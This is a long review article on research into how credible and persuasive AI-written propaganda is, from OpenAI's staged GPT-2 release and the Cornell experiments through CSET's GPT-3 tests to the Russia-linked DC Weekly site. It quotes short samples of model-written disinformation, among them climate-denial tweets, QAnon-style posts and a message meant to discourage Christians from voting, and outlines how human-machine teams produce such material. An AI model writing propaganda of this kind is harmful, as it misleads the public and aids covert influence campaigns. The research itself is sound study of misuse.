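# The credibility and persuasiveness of AI-generated propaganda: studies since GPT-2

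## What did the GPT-2 studies measure, and what was expected in 2019?

AI-generated propaganda is text meant to sway public opinion and written at least partly by a language model, a program that continues a passage by repeatedly predicting a likely next word. Covert political campaigns have usually relied on paid human writers, such as Russia's online "trolls". Once a program could produce a passable news article in seconds, researchers wanted to know whether readers would believe such text and whether it would change their views. Experiments on both questions began in 2019 with GPT-2, a model from the company OpenAI.

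### The staged release

OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019. It had built four versions, with 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts during training; more of them generally means more coherent text). The announcement, *Better language models*, listed misleading news articles and online impersonation among the possible malicious uses. OpenAI published only the smallest version at first. According to MIT Technology Review, in May it recast its decision to withhold the full model as a "staged release", in which larger versions would follow. The 355M version came out that month, the 774M version in August and the 1.5B version in November.

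Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) explained in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* that the delay gave OpenAI time to study the risks of each model size before releasing the next. Four outside institutions helped. One of them, Cornell University, studied how susceptible people are to disinformation written by language models. Sarah Kreps, a professor of government there, and Miles McCain, founder of the advocacy group Politiwatch, did the work. OpenAI wrote in its *GPT-2 6-month follow-up* in August that a partner's findings could still change its plan to release the largest model.

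### Credibility, agreement and attitude

Research of this kind uses three measures that are easy to confuse. Credibility is how believable or trustworthy readers find a text, whether or not it changes their minds. Thesis agreement is the share of respondents who agree or strongly agree with a one-sentence summary of an article's main claim. A policy attitude is a person's support for or opposition to a course of action, such as building a border wall, rather than their belief in a factual claim.

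A reader may find a news story very credible and agree that its claim is true without changing her policy attitude. For example, she may believe a report that hundreds of people in a migrant caravan have criminal records and still want the same amount of immigration as before, because her view depends on other things.

Kreps and McCain surveyed people on credibility and policy attitudes but did not ask whether they agreed with an article's thesis. Researchers added that question later, in work on GPT-3, OpenAI's much larger 2020 model. It would probably have been hard to write for GPT-2, because users could not easily make the model argue for a chosen point of view, as Kreps and McCain noted in a *Foreign Affairs* article (reposted by Majalla as *Not Your Father's Bots*). They imagined that a propagandist would write the opening lines, including the fabrication, and the model would supply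 a plausible body.

### Hand-picked stories about a ship

The first Cornell test followed that plan. Kreps, McCain and Brundage (2020) later published it as the first of three experiments in *All the News That's Fit to Fabricate*, which appeared online in November 2020 and in print in 2022. Brundage worked for OpenAI, which also gave the researchers free early access to the model. Kreps paid for the study from her own research funds.

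The researchers gave GPT-2 the first one or two paragraphs of a May 2019 *New York Times* article about the American seizure of a North Korean cargo ship and had it write the rest. They kept the continuations with the fewest grammatical and factual errors and the least drift off topic. For each model size, they recruited about 500 respondents through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks. Each respondent read either one synthetic story or the original article and rated it on a four-step scale from "very credible" to "not at all credible".

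Solaiman and colleagues reported that respondents considered stories from the 355M model credible about 66% of the time. The figure was about 75% for stories from the 774M and 1.5B models, statistically similar to the figure for the real article, and one 774M story scored higher than the real article.

In the 355M round, according to Majalla, 83% of readers found the *Times* original credible, compared with 72% for the best of three synthetic stories and 58% for the worst. The rounds with the larger models had only about 100 readers per story. With groups of that size, the margin of error for the difference between two stories is roughly 12 percentage points, so stories rated "statistically similar" could still differ in credibility. Every synthetic story also opened with genuine *Times* reporting, which probably made it more credible.

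Solaiman and colleagues describe the amount of curation inconsistently. In one note they write that the researchers kept the most readable 3 or 4 of 20 outputs, and in another that they kept the best 2 or 3 of 25. The online *Appendix* (2020) to the published article contains three stories for the 355M model and four for each of the two larger models. The four came in pairs, two for each length of prompt, so the "2" may be a count per prompt. The best evidence for the size of the pool is the *Foreign Affairs* article, where Kreps and McCain wrote that they chose three texts from 20 for the smallest model. "3 or 4 of 20" is therefore better supported, and if it is right, the researchers discarded at least four-fifths of what GPT-2 wrote.

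Even so, some conspicuous mistakes got through. In the *Appendix*, the researchers' examples of errors they screened for include a congressman who chairs a nonexistent "Congressional Foreign Trade Committee" and a claim that DPRK, the abbreviation of North Korea's official name, stands for the initials of Kim Jong Un's father. Both errors appear in stories that respondents read, and most readers of each story still called it credible.

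### Stories without curation

Hand-picked outputs show a model at its best, but typical output matters more for a mass campaign, so Kreps and McCain ran a follow-up in October 2019 with no human selection. OpenAI used each of the three models to generate 300 stories from the first sentence of the same *Times* article. A short program, StoryCleaner, removed only advertisements, newsletter prompts and unfinished last sentences. About 200 people per model each read a different story.

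This time the researchers combined three ratings into a credibility score. Respondents rated how believable, accurate and clear the story was, each from 1 to 4. The researchers added the three ratings and rescaled the sum from a range of 3 to 12 to a range of 1 to 10.

| Text | Hand-picked: share of readers finding it credible | Automated: mean score out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 355M | about 66% | 6.07 |
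| GPT-2 774M | about 75% | 6.72 |
| GPT-2 1.5B | about 75% | 6.91 |
| *Times* original | 83% (355M round) | no comparison |

If the rescaling was linear, it amounts to subtracting 2 from the sum. The largest model's 6.91 then corresponds to an average answer of 2.97 per question, almost exactly "somewhat" believable, accurate and clear. That is a decent score for unedited machine output, but the follow-up included no human-written article, so there is no way to tell how far 6.91 falls short of the score real news would get.

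Going from the 355M model to the 774M model raised the score by 0.65 points. Going from 774M to 1.5B added 0.19, too little to distinguish from chance in samples this small. In its post on the final release, OpenAI cited this small increase as a reason it was more inclined to release the full model. Solaiman and colleagues added that the 1.5B model's advantage came mainly from its best stories, but the evidence for this is thin. Of 200 readers, 19 gave a 1.5B story perfect marks on all three questions, compared with 14 of 200 for a 774M story. Kreps and colleagues compared the full distributions of scores and found no detectable difference between the two models.

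Many readers noticed mistakes but still rated the story as credible. Solaiman and colleagues attributed this to the weight readers gave to plausibility, which respondents cited as the basis for their score even when they pointed out inaccuracies or missing sources. Believability affected the overall rating more than accuracy did, and it differed less between models. This helps explain why a clearly more error-prone model was not rated even lower.

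Judging from their written comments, readers seem to have checked the stories against their general picture of North Korea and of the president. One reader of a 774M story remembered hearing about missile launches but "wasn't sure if the ambassadors name was correct", a detail few readers would have known. Another wrote of a 355M story, "Sounds like something Trump would let happen." But a different 355M reader rejected a story in which the United States and North Korea had fought two long nuclear wars. These are selected comments, so they don't show how common such reactions were. Kreps and McCain likewise observed in their Brookings Institution commentary, *Taking GPT-2 head-to-head with the New York Times*, that readers can spot grammatical and factual errors and still conclude that a story is authentic.

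Some respondents suspected "fake news", but none wrote that they thought a machine had produced the text. Kreps and colleagues concluded that people are "largely incapable of distinguishing between AI- and human-generated text". This goes a little beyond their data, because the questionnaires in the *Appendix* contain no question about whether a person or a program wrote the story. The conclusion rests on similar credibility ratings and on what respondents happened to mention.

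The respondents were also more often female, Democratic and college-educated than Americans in general. Solaiman and colleagues argued that educated readers notice errors more readily, which would make the scores an underestimate. In the partisan experiment of September 2019, college graduates were generally less credulous, which gives this argument some support.

### Did the stories change anyone's policy views?

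The researchers looked hardest for political effects in the partisan experiment, the second of the three in print. They chose immigration, a far more divisive subject than a seized ship, and recruited 1,506 people. Each person read one of nine texts about migrants heading for the US border. Three were original articles, from the left-leaning *Huffington Post*, the Associated Press in the centre and Fox News on the right. Three were continuations that the 1.5B model had written from the opening sentence of each original. The last three were the same continuations under a warning that the article might contain false or misleading information, including AI-generated content. The researchers generated 20 outputs, had two people rank them for quality, and used the top-ranked story.

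In their summary for the American Political Science Association, Kreps and colleagues reported that Democrats found the *Huffington Post* original most credible and Republicans the Fox News one, although the stories were not labeled with an outlet's name. The warning lowered both groups' trust in the left-leaning synthetic story. It did not change Democrats' view of the Fox-style one, which they had hardly believed to begin with.

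After reading the stories, respondents chose on a five-step scale whether immigration should increase, decrease or stay at its present level. No set of stories shifted their answers. Respondents did not react against stories from the opposing side or harden their positions after reading stories from their own. The stories did not change views on the border wall either, which Republicans favoured and Democrats opposed whatever they had read. In the same summary, the researchers wrote that sounding credible is not the same as persuading, at least on the topics they studied.

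This is the most important result of the GPT-2 work, but it is imprecise. The 1,506 participants were divided among nine texts, so about 167 people read each one. For a yes-or-no outcome, such as wanting less immigration, a comparison between two texts with that many readers has a margin of error of up to 11 percentage points. Combining the three political angles to compare all readers of original stories with all readers of unlabelled GPT-2 stories reduces the margin to about 6 points. Among Republicans alone, with about 47 readers per text, the margin for comparing two texts can reach 20 points. The experiment would probably have detected a large change in opinion, but it could have missed a shift of three or four points.

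The experiment also couldn't measure a persuasion effect as researchers usually define it, which is the difference in agreement between people who saw a message and comparable people who did not. Every participant read a story about migrants, and the researchers asked about immigration only afterwards. They could compare one story with another, left with right or human with machine, but they had no control group that read no story. If all nine texts had nudged opinion the same way, the experiment would have missed it. Each participant also read only one article, once, on a question where most Americans had long since taken sides.

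### The expectations of 2019

OpenAI and its partners wrote down several expectations that later research can check.

- Disinformation would become cheaper. Solaiman and colleagues recalled OpenAI's original concern that GPT-2 could lower the cost of campaigns, though they were unsure how to describe the risk and had found minimal evidence of misuse. Kreps and McCain were more definite in Majalla: as the technology improved, disinformation would become "cheaper, more prevalent, and more automated".
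- People would find it ever harder to recognise synthetic text. Solaiman and colleagues thought this likely as models advanced.
- Credibility gains from model size would shrink. This was a finding about three versions of GPT-2 more than a forecast, but Solaiman and colleagues presented it as diminishing returns to larger models, and it counted in favour of release.
- Better text alone would not be enough for major misuse. Platforms catch covert campaigns largely through signals outside the text, such as shared internet addresses, the timing of posts and the links between accounts. Solaiman and colleagues took some reassurance from this, since a better writing machine leaves those signals in place.

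In the main text of their report, Solaiman and colleagues did not forecast how much synthetic propaganda would change people's opinions. Kreps and McCain came closest to a forecast in Majalla. They warned that people would either come to discount everything they read or believe it, in which case foreign governments could influence them "at high speed and low cost", but they did not quantify either danger.

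## Could GPT-3 write disinformation that people believed?

GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as the largest GPT-2, and it can follow a written instruction or imitate a few examples. A user could therefore ask it for messages on a chosen theme, which had been very hard to get from GPT-2. Ben Buchanan, Andrew Lohn, Micah Musser and Katerina Sedova of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) spent six months working out what a propagandist could do with it. The public could not yet use GPT-3, but the researchers had free access. They published their results in May 2021 as *Truth, Lies, and Automation*.

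### Why the researchers studied human-machine teams

In this research, a human-machine team consists of the model and a person who writes or edits its instructions, selects from its output, or does both. The CSET researchers chose to study such teams partly because GPT-3 needs a prompt to write anything, and the quality of its output depends on how well a person writes the prompt.

They also thought a real campaign would work this way. Axios quoted them as writing that "no currently existing autonomous system could replace the entirety of the IRA", the Internet Research Agency, which was the Russian organisation behind the 2016 trolling campaign. Musser told an audience that the best results came from a person and a model working in quick rounds of feedback, according to Breaking Defense's *Researchers Warn Of ‘Dangerous’ Artificial Intelligence-Generated Disinformation At Scale* (2021).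 In one trial, GPT-3 wrote a news article about the June 2020 protest in Lafayette Park, Washington, and called the president "Mayor Trump". The researchers corrected such mistakes and showed the article to colleagues, most of whom had trouble telling whether a person or a machine had written it. A later experiment, described in a Stanford HAI policy brief (2024), measured how much prompt editing and curation add.

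### Six tasks and who judged them

The researchers tested GPT-3 on six jobs that are common in disinformation campaigns. They reached their verdicts in very different ways.

| Task | What GPT-3 had to write | Who judged it | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reiteration | Short, varied messages on one theme, such as climate change denial | The researchers | Excellent, with little human involvement |
| Elaboration | A medium-length story from a headline | A program that sorts text by news outlet | Good; extra training makes it consistent |
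| Manipulation | A news story rewritten with a slant | Georgetown students | Reasonably good, in a small study |
| Seeding | Posts that could start a new conspiracy theory | The researchers | Easily matches the style; effect on followers unknown |
| Wedging | Divisive messages aimed at racial, religious and other groups | The researchers | A human-machine team writes credible ones in minutes |
| Persuasion | Arguments for and against two foreign policies | A survey of Americans | Respondents changed their positions |

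The evidence on reiteration, seeding and wedging is the researchers' own reading of the output. They know the subject well, but they are not the audience a propagandist would target. In the reiteration test, they gave GPT-3 a handful of tweets denying climate change and had it write more. One result, reproduced in Dunhill's *AI Writes False News Remarkably Well With Little Human Input* (2021), attacks the activist Greta Thunberg as someone who "epitomizes all that is wrong with the attempted politicization of science". A message like this has few facts to get wrong. The researchers noted that GPT-3 does best with tweets because errors become more likely as a text gets longer.

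For the seeding test, the researchers imitated QAnon, an American conspiracy theory based on cryptic posts by "Q", an anonymous writer who poses as a government insider. They gave GPT-3 a one-sentence instruction and six of Q's posts, as reported in VICE News' *The Next QAnon Conspiracy Could Be Created By Robots*. GPT-3 produced similar posts featuring the theory's usual villains, such as Hillary Clinton. Vagueness and falsehood, which would spoil a news article, suit this genre. The researchers thought it unethical to test the posts on QAnon followers, and called the lack of such a test "a significant limitation" in a passage quoted by the security news site Threatpost. The test showed that GPT-3 can copy Q's style, but did not show whether anyone would believe the posts.

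One of the wedging messages tried to discourage Christians from voting by saying that it "doesn't save the soul of anyone". GPT-3 also used stereotypes and racist language for this task, which CSET singled out as a particular concern. The researchers called these messages "credible", but that was their own judgment, not the targeted groups'.

The other two writing tasks had outside checks, but weak ones. For elaboration, the researchers had GPT-3 write stories from headlines in the *New York Times*, the *Epoch Times* and the Chinese state-run *Global Times*, then used a classifier they had built themselves to predict which outlet each story resembled. It matched only 52% of the *New York Times* stories to the right paper, compared with about a third expected from random guessing. The match improved a good deal after fine-tuning (further training on a small set of examples), but the researchers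 fine-tuned GPT-2, not GPT-3. The classifier also measured only style, not whether the stories would convince readers.

In a test of manipulation, GPT-3 rewrote Associated Press reports to favour or attack someone. *Disinformation at Scale* (Lohn and Musser, 2021), a set of slides for the Black Hat security conference, includes its rewrite of a report headed "Trump doesn't ask backers to disperse after storming Capitol". GPT-3's version was titled "President Trump is Rightfully Disappointed" and described him as saddened by the chaos. According to Threatpost, 11 of the 20 rewrites each convinced at least one student that they were authentic. That is a low bar, and the other nine convinced no students. Infosecurity Magazine (2021) reported from the same conference that the rewrites scored lower for authenticity than the real articles.

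### The survey on Afghanistan and China

Persuasion was the only task the researchers tested on the public. They had GPT-3 write short statements for and against two policies, withdrawing the remaining American troops from Afghanistan and imposing sanctions on China. People then chose which statements to use. The team tailored some messages to the reader's political side.

The samples that Lohn and Musser showed are ordinary political arguments. One argument for withdrawing from Afghanistan is that the conflict is "a fruitless war" that has put the country in debt, and one against is that America has an interest in the region's stability. One argument for sanctions on China is that President Obama failed to stand up to China over hacking, and one against is that sanctions are "senseless self-harm" that would make China less willing to cooperate on climate change. These are opinions more than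 false reports, so the survey tested whether GPT-3 could help change a policy attitude and has little bearing on whether people would believe an invented fact.

Dunhill put the sample at 1,171 Americans. That figure is more reliable than the "around 1700" in Infosecurity Magazine, which comes from a report of a talk and may be a mistake. Respondents found the statements at least somewhat convincing 63% of the time, and 70% when a statement agreed with what they already thought, though these ratings are closer to a measure of credibility than of persuasion.

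CSET compared readers with a control group and reported that messages on both issues led respondents to change their positions. In the example given in its summary, the share of people opposed to China sanctions doubled after they read five messages against them. The summary doesn't include the starting percentage, or any figures for the pro-sanctions messages or for either side of the Afghanistan question. Without the starting percentage, it is hard to tell how many people changed their minds, because a doubling from 10% to 20% is a persuasion effect of 10 percentage points, while a doubling from 20% to 40% is an effect of 20 points.

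Other accounts of the survey give smaller numbers. Breaking Defense reported that the researchers said at a CSET event that readers of the anti-sanctions messages were 50% more likely than the control group to oppose sanctions. Dunhill wrote that messages on one issue, which he did not name, made people 54% more likely to agree with the position argued. If 20% of the control group opposed sanctions, "50% more likely" would mean 30% among readers and "doubled" would mean 40%, so both cannot describe the same comparison. "Doubled" is more credible because the researchers published it in their own report, but the size of the effect is still uncertain.

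A change this large is unlikely to be due to chance. If the researchers split the sample evenly between people who read arguments for a policy, people who read arguments against it and a control group, each group had about 390 people. The margin of error for the difference between two groups of that size is at most 7 percentage points.

The result looks very different from that of the GPT-2 experiment, in which stories about migrants had no detectable effect on policy views. A better model may not be the only reason. The Georgetown respondents read five messages instead of one, and the messages argued openly for a position. Most Americans also have firmer views on immigration than on sanctions against China. Any of these differences could have produced a larger effect even if the writing were no better.

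The survey also can't show how persuasive GPT-3 is on its own, because people selected every message that respondents read. Testing that would have required another group to read whatever GPT-3 produced first. And without human-written messages for comparison, the survey can't show that GPT-3 contributed anything a person could not have. A staff member might have written five equally effective messages in half an hour.

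The Next Web's *GPT-3's ability to 'write disinformation' is being wildly overstated by the media* (2021) praised the research but objected to headlines about GPT-3 duping people, since even its tweet-length output needed heavy human curation. This is a fair complaint about the headlines but a weaker objection to the report, which was about human-machine teams from the start. The article also claimed that a person could invent such messages far more cheaply than GPT-3. That is hard to reconcile with Lohn and Musser's estimate of about two cents for a tweet that takes the machine a second and a half to write, although the estimate excludes the wages of whoever sorts the good tweets from the bad.

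### Is this a low-end estimate?

CSET described its results as "a low-end estimate" of what systems like GPT-3 can offer. It argued that a hostile government would have more money and technical skill than four researchers, and no ethics rules. Such a government could fine-tune the model on its own propaganda, or send out thousands of messages and keep the ones that spread.

This is a convincing claim about how much propaganda a team could produce and how good it would be. The researchers had six months with an early version of GPT-3, which much stronger models have since replaced.

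The survey is much weaker evidence that GPT-3 could change people's minds. It showed five selected messages to people who had agreed to read them, then asked for their opinions. On a real social network, many users would scroll past the messages and others would see replies arguing the opposite, so the survey probably overestimates their effect. Musser acknowledged "a lot of uncertainty" about the findings, including how long the effects last. But he also argued, according to Infosecurity Magazine, that if mediocre arguments can shift opinion, a propagandist may not need good ones, only a great many of them.

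Distributing a great many messages is harder than writing them, and the researchers based their main advice on this. Lohn and Musser considered a campaign that wanted to write 1% of all tweets, or about 8.5 million a day. It would need roughly 150 copies of GPT-3 running constantly, at $65 million a year, which a large state could afford. But if each account posted 24 times a day, the campaign would also need about 350,000 accounts. Registering and running them leaves the kind of traces outside the text that OpenAI and its partners were already relying on in 2019. So the researchers advised platforms to look for fake accounts rather than try to work out who or what had written a text. This advice is less useful against a campaign that posts through a few popular accounts or its own news sites, because it needs far fewer fake accounts.

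### Telling GPT-3's tweets from human ones

The case for ignoring authorship depends on readers being unable to recognise machine-written text, which the Georgetown team had tested only on colleagues and students. Spitale, Biller-Andorno and Germani (2023) ran a larger test in *AI model GPT-3 (dis)informs us better than humans*. They chose 11 subjects that attract false claims, among them vaccines, climate change, 5G and the flat Earth. For each subject they collected ten tweets from real Twitter users and ten from GPT-3, with five true and five false in each set. In October and November 2022 they recruited people through Facebook advertisements, mostly in English-speaking countries, and analysed 697 complete responses. Each person saw one tweet per subject and judged whether it was accurate or misinformation and whether a real person or an AI had written it.

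Participants did no better than chance at telling GPT-3's tweets from human ones. They answered "real person" for 63% of the tweets in each group. Taking the quiz seems to have shown them how hard the task was, since their confidence in spotting AI text fell from about 2.7 to 1.7 on a five-point scale. This is better evidence than the GPT-2 studies offered, because participants had to judge who had written the text.

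On the first question people did well, whoever the author was.

| Share of tweets judged correctly | Written by Twitter users | Written by GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|
| False tweets | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| True tweets | 0.72 | 0.84 |

Readers would accept about 8 of every 100 false tweets written by humans and 11 of every 100 written by GPT-3. Spitale and colleagues acknowledged that this statistically significant difference was small, but argued that it could matter to public health when false claims circulate in huge numbers. Readers also accepted more of GPT-3's true tweets, by 12 points, four times the difference for false ones. The study therefore supports the claim that GPT-3 informs people better than humans do more strongly than the claim that it disinforms them better. People took about 20 seconds to judge GPT-3's tweets, against 26 for those by humans, and the researchers suggested that GPT-3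 writes more clearly.

The researchers filtered GPT-3's output but did not rewrite it, so this experiment comes closer than the Georgetown survey to showing what the model does without a human editor. When they asked for false tweets, GPT-3 produced them in 80 of 102 cases and otherwise wrote accurate ones. They dropped those accurate tweets, along with any tweet whose accuracy the two assessors disagreed on.

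The setting probably made readers more alert than usual, because they knew that some tweets were false and expected a score at the end. They had probably also seen many of the claims before, such as that the Earth is flat, which helps explain why they caught about nine in ten of the false tweets. Spitale and colleagues did not ask whether anyone's beliefs had changed. The human tweets came from a random sample of users, some of whom no doubt wrote carelessly, so GPT-3's three-point advantage over them is weak evidence that it could match a professional propagandist.

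## Is GPT-3 propaganda as persuasive as propaganda written by people?

In *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?*, Goldstein, Chao and colleagues (2024) at CSET and Stanford University compared propaganda written by GPT-3 with articles written by professional propagandists. As far as they knew, no one had done this before. They took six articles from covert campaigns probably linked to the Iranian or Russian state, had GPT-3 write its own versions, and asked Americans whether they agreed with the main claim.

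### How the researchers made the articles

The six originals were 151 to 308 words long. One reported that Saudi Arabia would help pay for the wall on the US–Mexico border. Washington Monthly's *AI Can Make You Believe Russian Propaganda* (2023) listed this among the "demonstrably false claims". Another quoted the president of Germany as saying that 80% of American drone attacks target civilians. Three were about Syria and one was about sanctions on Iran and Russia. Some claims are more debatable than false, such as the claim that Western sanctions left Syria short of medical supplies.

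For the border wall, the researchers gave GPT-3 one or two sentences from the original that made the Saudi claim, plus three complete propaganda articles on unrelated subjects. The sentences supplied the topic, and the articles showed what style and structure to imitate. They did the same for the other topics and collected three outputs for each topic, 18 in all. They threw out texts that were much shorter or longer than the human-written ones. Unlike Kreps and McCain in their first test of GPT-2, they did not select for quality.

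The generated articles were unpolished. Stafford's newsletter review, which shares the paper's title, *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?*, reprints one of the drone articles and calls it "a bit clunky". The article also gives contradictory figures for deaths from drone attacks, first more than ten a day, then seven a month and four a week.

### What readers agreed with

In December 2021 the survey company Lucid recruited a sample that resembled the American adult population in geography and demographics. After removing people who failed attention checks or finished in under three minutes, the researchers had 8,221 respondents.

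The researchers summarized each original article in a one-sentence thesis, such as "Saudi Arabia committed to help fund the US–Mexico border wall". Each respondent first rated the theses for four of the six topics without reading anything about them, which provided the control. They then read one article on each of the two remaining topics, either an original or a GPT-3 version, and rated those theses. Some people therefore rated the Saudi claim without reading about it, while others rated it just after reading a news story that presented it as fact. Everyone was in the control for some topics and a reader for others, although Stanford HAI's *The Disinformation Machine* (2024) describes three separate groups of people. The comparison is still fair because the topics each person read about were chosen at random.

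The table gives agreement with the thesis, averaged over the six topics. The third column is the persuasion effect in percentage points, and the last compares it with the effect of the original propaganda.

| What respondents had read | Thesis agreement | Effect | Share of the original's effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing on the topic (control) | 24.4% | – | – |
| Original propaganda | 47.4% | 23.0 | 100% |
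| All GPT-3 outputs | 43.5% | 19.1 | 83% |
| GPT-3, curated | 45.6% | 21.2 | 92% |
| GPT-3, edited prompts | 46.4% | 22.0 | 96% |
| GPT-3, edited prompts, best of three outputs | 52.7% | 28.3 | 123% |

The original propaganda won over about 23 people in every 100, and propaganda written by GPT-3 without any human help won over about 19. Both effects were similar across political parties, demographic groups and news habits. Washington Monthly wrote that the original propaganda persuaded about half of the respondents, but that figure is twice too high because it includes people who would have agreed anyway.

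GPT-3's average includes some failures. Most of its articles were about as persuasive as the original on the same topic, but one of the three on Syrian oil and two of the three on the border wall were significantly less persuasive. A propagandist who published GPT-3's first article about the wall would probably have published a weak one.

### How much did people add?

The researchers tried two ways of improving on this. In the first, a person read all 18 outputs and removed the two that did not make the intended claim in either the title or the text. This raised agreement by 2.1 points to 45.6%. The remaining gap of 1.8 points between GPT-3 and the original propaganda was small enough to be due to chance.

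The second was to edit the prompts. The original prompts contained typos and grammatical errors, so the researchers edited them as a fluent English speaker might after joining the campaign. They corrected the three example articles and replaced the sentences from the original propaganda article with their own plain-English thesis. This raised agreement by 2.9 percentage points, to 46.4%. Because they made both changes at once, it is impossible to tell which one helped.

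These gains are modest. CSET stressed in 2021 that GPT-3 worked best in a human-machine team, but here the model achieved 83% of the original's effect without anyone improving its output. People mostly helped by screening out the occasional article that missed the point, and checking 18 short articles takes perhaps half an hour.

The largest figure in the table, 52.7%, needs more caution. For each topic, the researchers took the three articles GPT-3 had written from edited prompts and counted only the one that had produced the most agreement among survey respondents. Stanford HAI attributed the 52.7% to discarding articles that failed to make the intended point, but that milder form of curation produced the 45.6% figure.

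Stafford objected that the result is true by definition, because dropping the lower scores has to raise the average, and concluded that it means nothing. That conclusion goes too far, because if some articles really are more persuasive than others, a campaign could benefit from testing them on a small audience first to find the best ones. But part of the gain must be luck, since three equally good articles would still get slightly different scores, and the highest would look better than it was.

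If the researchers divided readers evenly among the six originals and 36 GPT-3 articles, about 390 people read each one. By a rough calculation, picking the highest of three scores with groups of that size inflates the result by at most about 2 points. Subtracting 2 leaves GPT-3 roughly 3 points ahead of the original propaganda, which is about the margin of error for that comparison. Goldstein and colleagues mention no correction for this inflation in the main text. A cleaner method would be to choose the best articles using half of the respondents and measure their effect on the other half.

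The comparison also favors GPT-3, which had three attempts at each topic while the human propagandists had one. If the propagandists had supplied three articles on the border wall, the best would probably have beaten their average too. So the 123% figure is good evidence that testing several drafts helps, but it does little to show that GPT-3 writes better propaganda than people do.

### Why was the effect so large?

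An effect of 23 points from a single short article is very large for political persuasion. In *All the News That's Fit to Fabricate*, Kreps and colleagues detected no change in views on immigration. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026), whole conversations with an AI shifted attitudes by about 8 points on average, but that estimate is very uncertain and is not a change in the share of people who agree.

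One reason is that the respondents said whether they agreed with the article immediately after reading it. Stafford imagined one of them reasoning that the researchers had just told her something was true, so perhaps it was. Such a person has not necessarily changed her mind in any lasting way. She may have relied on the article because she had no other information about Saudi Arabia and the wall. Stafford questioned what the results mean, but he praised the study's rigour. The researchers had registered their plan in advance and published their data, and he was 90% sure that he would get the same numbers if he repeated the study.

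Another reason is that many of the claims were probably new to the respondents. Goldstein told Stanford HAI that people may know little about these foreign policy issues and may not have made up their minds, and that AI propaganda might have less effect on a choice such as which candidate to vote for. Gallegos and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, chose policies on which people had weak prior views because persuasion is easier to detect there.

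Agreement with an article's thesis is also easier to change than an attitude toward a policy. In *Don't Panic Yet*, Simon and Altay (2025) cite numerous studies in which fact-checking reliably corrected false beliefs but had a negligible effect on how people felt about a candidate or planned to vote. Those studies tested corrections, but spreading falsehoods probably also changes beliefs more than attitudes. Goldstein and colleagues report no measure of whether readers changed their views on the wall, sanctions or drone strikes.

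The experiment also can't show how long the new beliefs lasted. For ethical reasons, the researchers told respondents at the end that the articles came from propaganda sources and might contain false information, so nobody could later measure how the propaganda's effect would have faded on its own.

All of this affects the original propaganda and GPT-3's versions alike. The 23 points are therefore a poor estimate of how much an article would persuade someone who came across it online, but the finding that GPT-3 achieved most of the original's effect is more reliable.

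The comparison between GPT-3 and the original propaganda is not entirely safe, though, because people may mostly repeat what they have just read. If they do, any article that states the claim clearly will get a similar score, whether or not it is skilful propaganda. Some of the results fit this explanation. Dropping the two articles that left out the claim closed about half of the gap between GPT-3 and the originals, and giving GPT-3 the claim in plain English closed about three-quarters of it. But three articles did significantly worse than the originals, and only two of the 18 left out their claim, so at least one article stated its claim and still persuaded fewer people. Clarity was not the only thing that mattered, but it may have mattered more here than it would with readers who were free to stop reading or look for a second source.

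### Did the measure favour GPT-3?

Goldstein and colleagues raised another objection to their own study. They decided what the main point of each original article was and used that reading both to instruct GPT-3 and to write the survey question. If they had misread an article, GPT-3's version would have argued for the wrong point, and the survey would have counted agreement with that point as successful persuasion.

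GPT-3 could have an advantage even if the researchers read the original articles correctly. They found some of the originals hard to summarise because they made several points. A 250-word article that makes three claims will probably persuade fewer people of any one of them than an article by a program that has been told which claim matters. The advantage was greatest with edited prompts, which gave GPT-3 the exact sentence that respondents later rated.

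In reply, the researchers compared the articles on qualities that do not depend on the thesis. They asked respondents whether an article was trustworthy, whether it seemed intended to report facts or to convince, whether it was well written, and whether its author seemed to be a native English speaker. GPT-3's articles did at least as well as the original propaganda on all of these.

That answers part of the objection. It shows that GPT-3's articles would not stand out among real propaganda, but it can't show that the persuasion scores were fair, because an article can be well written and trustworthy without convincing anyone of its main point. The researchers also conceded that the benchmark "may not be a very high bar". Only 38.7% of respondents found the originals trustworthy and 52.4% thought them well written. GPT-3 came close to the kind of propaganda that covert campaigns publish,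 which is the relevant standard for judging what they would gain from using it. The experiment did not test whether GPT-3 could match a skilled columnist writing in her first language.

The researchers thought their estimate of GPT-3's persuasiveness relative to human-written propaganda might be a lower bound, because models were improving and a campaign could show people many articles instead of one. But a human-run campaign can also show people many articles, so the second reason favours AI only if people could not write enough of them without it.

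### DC Weekly, a propaganda site that switched to AI

In September 2023, researchers got a chance to study that question of volume in a real campaign. DC Weekly presented itself as a Washington news outlet with more than 20 years of history and 17 journalists. Linvill and Warren (2023), in *Infektion's Evolution*, found that no such newspaper had existed and that none of the journalists appeared to be genuine. They linked the site to Russia. Its main purpose was apparently to make invented stories look respectable, including one that the wife of Ukraine's president had spent $1.1 million at Cartier in New York. That story began with a video of a supposed shop intern, who was actually a student living in Saint Petersburg. It then appeared on African news sites before DC Weekly published it for American readers.

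To surround its fake stories with ordinary news, the fake newspaper DC Weekly had copied about 400 articles a week for over a year, mostly from the Russian state broadcaster RT and the right-wing American site The Gateway Pundit. It replaced their names with its own, which led to absurd errors, such as calling The Gateway Pundit's founder "the founder of DCWeekly".

On 20 September 2023 the site began publishing rewritten articles instead, many of them based on Fox News stories. That day, it turned a weather report into "FOX Weather's Exploitative Coverage of Hurricane Lee: Profiting off Fear and Misery". Linvill and Warren estimate that the operators carelessly published the language model's comments on its instructions in under 1% of cases. One article ended with a note that it had "a cynical tone in line with the given instructions", and another named the model as GPT-3. The operators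 also had a model score articles for importance, probably to decide which to use.

*Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) compared the site before and after the switch, using 22,889 articles from April to November 2023. Daily output rose 2.4-fold. The baseline excludes the two months before the switch, when the site had slowed down, because including them would have exaggerated the increase.

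It is less clear that AI caused the rise. Copying an article word for word takes even less work than having a model rewrite it, so the effort of writing can't have held the site back before. Wack and colleagues acknowledge that other things may have changed inside the operation at the same time. AI probably helped mainly by letting the operators use new sources. They could now take a neutral report from a mainstream outlet, or a Russian-language one, and give it the slant they wanted without obvious plagiarism.

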